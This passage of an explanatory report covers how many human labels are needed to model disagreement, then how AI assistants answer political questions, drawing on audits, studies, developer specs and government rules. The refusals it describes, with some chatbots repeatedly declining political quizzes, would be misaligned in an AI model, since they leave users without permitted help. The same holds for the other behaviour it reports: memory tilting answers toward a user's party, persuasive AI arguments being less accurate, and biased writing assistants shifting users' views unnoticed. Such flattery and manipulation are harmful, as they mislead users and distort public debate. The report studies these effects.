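V_items is the variance between items, and V_labels is the variance between labels on the same item. On a fixed budget, adding annotators to each item can only make the estimate less precise, because it leaves money for fewer items. If V_items is 0.05 and V_labels is 0.20, 1,000 labels give a margin of error of 3.1 points with one annotator per item and 5.2 points with ten.

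Experiments on ranking systems by human ratings support this. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rankings were consistently more stable when raters assessed n documents once each than when they assessed half as many twice.

However, one label per item can't show whether people disagree about that item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest number of labels that makes an evaluation reproducible while accounting for disagreement. For every dataset they tested, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on at least one measure. The smallest totals almost always involved more than ten annotators per item, and measures that reflect the full spread of responses did better with more annotators. These totals are for testing models, and training may take many more labels.

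In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained models on about 3,100 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained models on the judgements of 3 to 100 people per pair, then tested them on new pairs. The tests measured how closely a model's probabilities matched the proportions of people giving each answer, and whether the model was most uncertain about the pairs that people disagreed on most. Models trained on all 100 judgements did better than models trained on majority labels, and the table shows how much of that improvement was achieved with each number of annotators.

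| Annotators per item | Matching the proportions | Identifying disputed items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Matching the proportions depends mostly on the size of the largest share, which a few annotators are enough to estimate. Identifying disputed items also depends on the smaller shares, which take more annotators to estimate. Kohli found a similar pattern in DICES, where three annotators per item achieved 90% of the improvement in matching proportions and 62% of the improvement in identifying disputed items.

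Developers can't get the same result just by making a model less confident about everything. Kohli tried this at five strengths, and the correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's disagreement never rose above 0.49, compared with 0.64 for models trained on all the judgements.

The number of pairs stayed the same, so the study doesn't show how to divide a fixed budget between more pairs and more labels per pair. The disagreements were about the meaning of sentences, and political questions might need different numbers of labels. An older study of the same kind of task, *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017), likewise found that 15 to 20 labels per item came close to the proportions in a much larger crowd.

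Developers can reduce the cost of labeling by choosing whom to ask. *ACTOR* (2023) describes a model with a separate output for each annotator, which researchers used to choose who would label each new text. The model performed about as well as one trained on all the labels, with around 30% of the annotation budget.

### Choosing questions for a new user

A new user will answer only a few questions, so each one should reveal as much as possible. The usual approach is to choose the question with the highest mutual information, which is the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the user. For a choice between A and B, when the user is equally likely to be one of two types, it is

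$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac{H(p_1)+H(p_2)}{2},\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each type chooses A, and p̄ is their average.

Suppose a new user is equally likely to share Ana's taste for brevity or Ben's taste for detail. Someone like Ana would choose a one-sentence answer over a one-page answer 96% of the time, and someone like Ben 10% of the time. The user's choice between the two gives 0.64 bits of information about their type, and 1 bit would identify it with certainty. A question where 60% of one type and 40% of the other prefer the first answer gives 0.03 bits, about a twentieth as much. A question that 90% of both types answer the same way gives none, although a developer who judged questions by agreement would rate it highly.

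*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies this to robots that learn from people's choices between two movements. It also allows for inattention: if a person overlooked a feature, the robot leaves that feature out when interpreting their choice. The same problem arises with long answers, where a user may choose by length without noticing the content.

Asking questions also delays the answer users want. *PrefDisco* (2025) treats each turn as a decision either to ask about one more preference or to answer, and it defines preferences separately for each problem because they can vary between problems. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), the model asks a fixed number of questions and writes a profile from the replies. The model that answers the request must use only the preferences in the profile and neutral defaults for everything else. This reduces the risk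 of inferring unrelated preferences, such as guessing a user's politics from their formatting preferences.

### Ranges for particular tasks

The right number of labels depends on the purpose. These ranges come from the calculations and experiments above, and from Google's study of advertisements.

| Task | Approximate number | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the share of a population holding a view, to within 5 points | 320 people for a 30% share, 385 for an even split | Requires a random sample |
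| Estimate one group's view on one question better than the pool does | More than 4 labels for a 25-point gap, more than 100 for a 5-point gap | The developer doesn't know the gap in advance |
| Train a model to match how people divide on an item | About 10 annotators per item | Tested on the meaning of sentences |
| Train a model to identify disputed items | 20 to 50 annotators per item | Same |
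| Compare models while allowing for disagreement | Up to 1,000 labels, usually with more than 10 annotators per item | Applies to at least one measure per dataset |
| Adapt a reward model to a new person | 10 to 50 labels | Usually gains only a point or two |
| Train a model to apply a written policy | 250 to 450 expert labels | Models still agreed with experts less than experts agreed with each other |

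The label requirements multiply when a developer wants several of these things at once. A developer who wants to record how each of four groups divides on 1,000 contested questions, with 20 annotators per group on each question, needs 80,000 labels. If each person labels 50 questions, that takes 1,600 people, 400 from each group.

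## What happens when assistants answer political questions

Even if a developer had enough labels to learn every user's political preferences, people would still disagree about whether an assistant should tailor its answers to them. A voter who asks about a Senate race may want an answer that fits their views. The outcome also affects everyone else, who may prefer that all voters get the same answer.

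Millions of people already ask assistants political questions, and some assistants keep a record of earlier conversations. Researchers can therefore measure how much the answers vary with the user, and which way they lean when the assistant has no information about the user.

### ChatGPT's memory and the 2026 midterms

ChatGPT's memory feature uses a person's earlier conversations to shape later answers, even if the person never asked it to remember anything. Researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) tested whether this changes political answers. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the US midterm elections, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races.

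Participants first told the researchers their party, ideology and voting plans, but the researchers didn't share these with ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent questions to ChatGPT through each participant's own account. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news. One was "How have the tariffs affected the country?"

The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the repeats showed how much answers vary by chance. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

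With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, or a little under a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. If slant scores follow a bell curve, an answer with memory on has about a 53% chance of being more favourable to the user's party than one with memory off, compared with 50% if memory had no effect. Answers with memory on were at least a point closer to the user's party 19% of the time and at least a point further away 14% of the time.

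The shift was 0.11 standard deviations for Democrats and 0.08 for Republicans, though the Republican shift could be due to chance. The judges found that ChatGPT outright recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on.

Memory affected answers about local election news, such as what happened at a rally, the most. On those questions, an answer with memory and one without differed by at least a point 38% of the time, compared with 24% for two answers with the same memory setting. For Democratic users, turning memory on also reduced the share of answers that named the Republican first, from 56% to 48%.

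Princeton CITP calls the analysis preliminary and warns that the numbers may change. The participants were people willing to install an extension, and one of the judges came from the company whose product the audit tested. The comparison may also miss some personalisation, because a model can often access a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. The audit measured single answers, so it can't show whether a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation matters to someone who asks about politics every week.

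### Six models on Swedish politics

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by Chalmers University of Technology, examines how models write about politics when they have no information about the user. Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026 prompted the study. The researchers took 97 policy proposals from three popular voting advice applications, online questionnaires that match voters to parties, and added ten of their own.

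They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as an essay, a speech or a social media caption. The tasks came from a set of 3,916 that *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) had drawn from real user requests. Each prompt came in a neutral version, a version calling the proposal a good idea and a version calling it a bad one. Six models received all the prompts in Swedish and produced 148,302 responses, of which 146,350 were usable.

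Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each text as a refusal or placed it on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con". With a neutral prompt, GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, wrote mostly balanced or ambivalent texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, did so on nine, and mostly wrote entirely supportive texts on 50.

Bruinsma and colleagues turned the classifications into a score for each proposal, from −2 (every text argues only against it) to +2 (every text argues only for it). Grok's scores differed most from the others' on migration, crime and gender.

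| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Allow the deportation of people with dual citizenship | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |

In the last two rows, the other five models on average wrote in favour of both a third legal gender and the repeal of the Gender Recognition Act, although these are aims of opposite sides. No model mostly opposed any proposal under neutral prompts. A model can therefore end up in the political middle either by giving both sides or by supporting whatever proposal the user names.

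All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, but no model was closer to one party than to another by a statistically significant margin. The distances are also hard to interpret because the researchers coded each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, with no zero. A perfectly balanced model would therefore be 1 to 2 points from every party, and closest to whichever party most often gave the milder answer, regardless of that party's politics.

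All six models usually followed instructions. They supported the proposal in 83% to 93% of texts when the prompt called it a good idea, and opposed it in 97% to 99% when the prompt called it a bad one.

In Chalmers University of Technology's press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma said that the models can't be described as supporting any party. The researchers had prepared 540 texts for people to classify as a check on Gemini, but they published before completing this check. They also sent every prompt without a user's history, and Bruinsma named user history as something to study next.

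### Slant that both sides see

A program's rating of political slant may not match what readers notice, so the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed Americans pairs of anonymous answers to the same political question and asked which way each leaned. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) summarises the study, which covers 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people on 24 models and 30 topics.

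Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

Readers across parties saw a slant, which makes it less likely that the ratings mainly reflect Republicans' dislike of the answers. But readers can share a mistaken impression, and an accurate answer can look partisan when the facts favour one side.

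Instructing the models to be neutral made their answers look less left-leaning, especially to Republicans, and made users more satisfied. A developer can therefore reduce this kind of slant without knowing anything about the user.

Results from survey questions about American politics are similar. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, a 2025 comparison of 41 models with 60,000 American survey respondents, placed every model on the Democratic side. It prompted the models to answer as voters taking a survey, which is very different from how most people use an assistant. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, the think tank Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. In the Swedish study, a later Claude model refused less than 1% of writing tasks.

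### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI revised its *Model Spec* after asking the public about particular answers. Under the October 2025 edition, an assistant should give a balanced answer by default but argue one side if asked. For example, it should give arguments for and against if a user asks whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, but it should argue that cities should limit buildings to three storeys if a user requests that argument. In the terms used earlier, the default is Overton pluralism and arguing one side on request is steerable pluralism. Where there is no reasonable opposing view, the assistant should answer plainly.

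Companies that build products on OpenAI's models have more freedom. In one example in the Model Spec, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The model should then argue that view even when a user asks what it believes, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

OpenAI also tests its models for political bias. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), its researchers wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic in five versions running from strongly liberal to strongly conservative wording. Another OpenAI model then scored the answers for five faults:

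- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing political questions without a good reason.

OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones. Strongly worded liberal questions made answers more biased than strongly worded conservative ones did. The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses, including recipes and computer code, show signs of political bias. If one response in 100 were political, up to 1% of political answers could be biased under that estimate.

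These results don't conflict with the Princeton audit, because OpenAI varied the wording of the question and the audit varied the use of the person's history. OpenAI also left web search out of its evaluation, while the audit found its largest effect on questions about local news.

Anthropic calls its aim for Claude "even-handedness". It tests for this by giving the model pairs of requests for the same help, written from opposite political sides. This would show whether the model writes a better essay for one side than for the other.

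xAI appears to have a different aim. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish study's researchers, said in the press release that Musk has stated he wants Grok to be closer to his own political views.

### What governments require

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful on factual questions and ideologically neutral, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma they must not favour. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them, so the order still allows one-sided text on request.

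Neutrality is hard to enforce without a way to measure it. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall objected that the administration's effort still lacked guidance on defining or measuring ideological bias and on avoiding government censorship. Until better tools exist, he wrote, technology executives effectively decide their models' political leanings. He thought this could lead to healthy competition between models with different views, or to media controlled by billionaires.

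China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites the overthrow of the state. A service that follows these rules can adapt to its users' politics only within those limits. In the Swedish study, the Chinese model DeepSeek had a profile much like those of Claude, Gemini and Mistral. But none of the 107 proposals was about China, so the study can't show how such rules affect answers abroad.

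A study by Meta's Oversight Board found that leading chatbots were far more likely to criticise democratic leaders than authoritarian ones, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026). The finding raised fears that chatbots could spread state censorship across borders.

Companies may also adapt an assistant to one country. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, local versions of ChatGPT may change only the lowest level of rules, called guidelines, unless the law requires more. The rule against avoiding controversial topics is a guideline. In OpenAI's example, an assistant asked about Tiananmen Square should describe the 1989 massacre and its censorship in China. A local version could in principle relax this rule, although OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes, including those made because of local laws.

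National versions also have a practical use, because they could correct mistakes about parties and laws without taking the side of the country's majority. Researchers quoted in University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) warn that developers train most chatbots mainly on English-language and typically American sources, so nobody knows how well they cover Danish politics. The researchers advise against using chatbots for political advice. Bruinsma and colleagues, however, suggest that American and Chinese models capture Swedish parties' positions relatively well.

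### Arguments for and against adapting to the user

Supporters of adaptation point out that a uniform answer also has a slant. If both parties see an assistant's answers as left-leaning, treating everyone alike gives conservatives an answer that leans against them. In a country where most people hold one view, a default based on majority approval has the same effect on the minority. Adults also choose their own newspapers, and few people think a newspaper wrongs its readers by sharing their outlook.

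The first argument supports correcting the default more than adapting it, since a simple instruction to be neutral reduced the slant for everyone. Adapting it would also probably raise satisfaction only slightly, since people in Stray and colleagues' survey approved of balanced answers nearly as much as answers that favored their own side.

The newspaper comparison is weaker when the reader hasn't chosen the adaptation. Voting advice applications are an example of adaptation that users do choose. According to The Local's *Nine in ten Swedes believe AI generated fake images will influence election* (2026), these questionnaires and the party leaders' debates are the main tools that help Swedes decide how to vote. A user states a position on each issue, and the program compares it with every party's. The result is personal, but the user knows what information went into it, and the parties' positions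 are the same for everyone. With ChatGPT's memory, a remark about work or family made months earlier might affect an answer about a candidate.

Critics worry that an assistant that adapts to its users will flatter them. In the survey The Local reported, more than four in ten Swedes expect AI to reduce people's understanding of their political opponents by confirming existing opinions, while 7% expect the opposite. These are public predictions, and the Princeton audit found only a slight movement in that direction.

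There is firmer evidence that slanted text can change opinions without people noticing. In experiments described in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*, people who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its position. Most didn't realise that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them, and warning them before or afterwards didn't reduce the effect, so disclosure alone may be a poor safeguard. These assistants pushed people towards a set position, whereas memory moves answers towards a view the user already holds, so memory would more likely entrench opinions than change them.

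Adapting answers to each user could also divide the public. Private answers are harder to compare than newspapers, which anyone can buy. In the Princeton audit, memory moved Democrats' and Republicans' answers 0.19 standard deviations apart. That is too little to give them different pictures of an election, but a developer could widen the gap by training a model to maximise each user's approval.

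An answer may affect people who never read it. If an assistant gives supporters of deportation a more favourable account of deporting dual citizens, the dual citizens can't object because they don't see the answer. A reward model personalised to those supporters also has no labels from the dual citizens.

### Tone, emphasis and factual claims

Much of the dispute depends on which part of an answer changes. OpenAI's evaluation allows a model to match a user's tone but requires its reasoning, coverage and facts to stay neutral. The table applies this rule to the question about tariffs.

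| What changes | How two users' answers might differ | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | One is casual and the other formal | Allowed |
| Emphasis | One starts with shop prices and the other with factory jobs | Coverage must stay neutral |
| Factual claims | One states that prices rose and the other that they didn't | Not allowed |

Adapting tone to each user is the easiest to defend because everyone gets the same information, while adapting factual claims is the hardest because at least one user ends up misinformed. Training a model to persuade may also lead it to misinform users, even if nobody intends it. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that in experiments with almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom, the AI arguments that changed the most minds tended to be the least accurate.

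ChatGPT's memory seems to slant its political answers by changing what they emphasise. Princeton CITP concluded that this was the probable cause after finding no change in the political leaning of the sources cited or in how positively the answers described each candidate. Emphasis is the difficult case because it can make an answer misleading even if every sentence in it is true.

But an assistant can adapt its emphasis to a person's interests without favouring their party. One of the audit's questions came from a voter who cared most about the cost of living. Comparing both candidates' plans for prices would address that concern evenly, while giving one candidate's plans and the other's failures would take a side. A rating of overall slant can't fully separate these, because a subject the user often discusses may happen to favour one party. To tell them apart, a developer could check whether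 answers with memory on still give both candidates' positions on whichever subject they emphasise.
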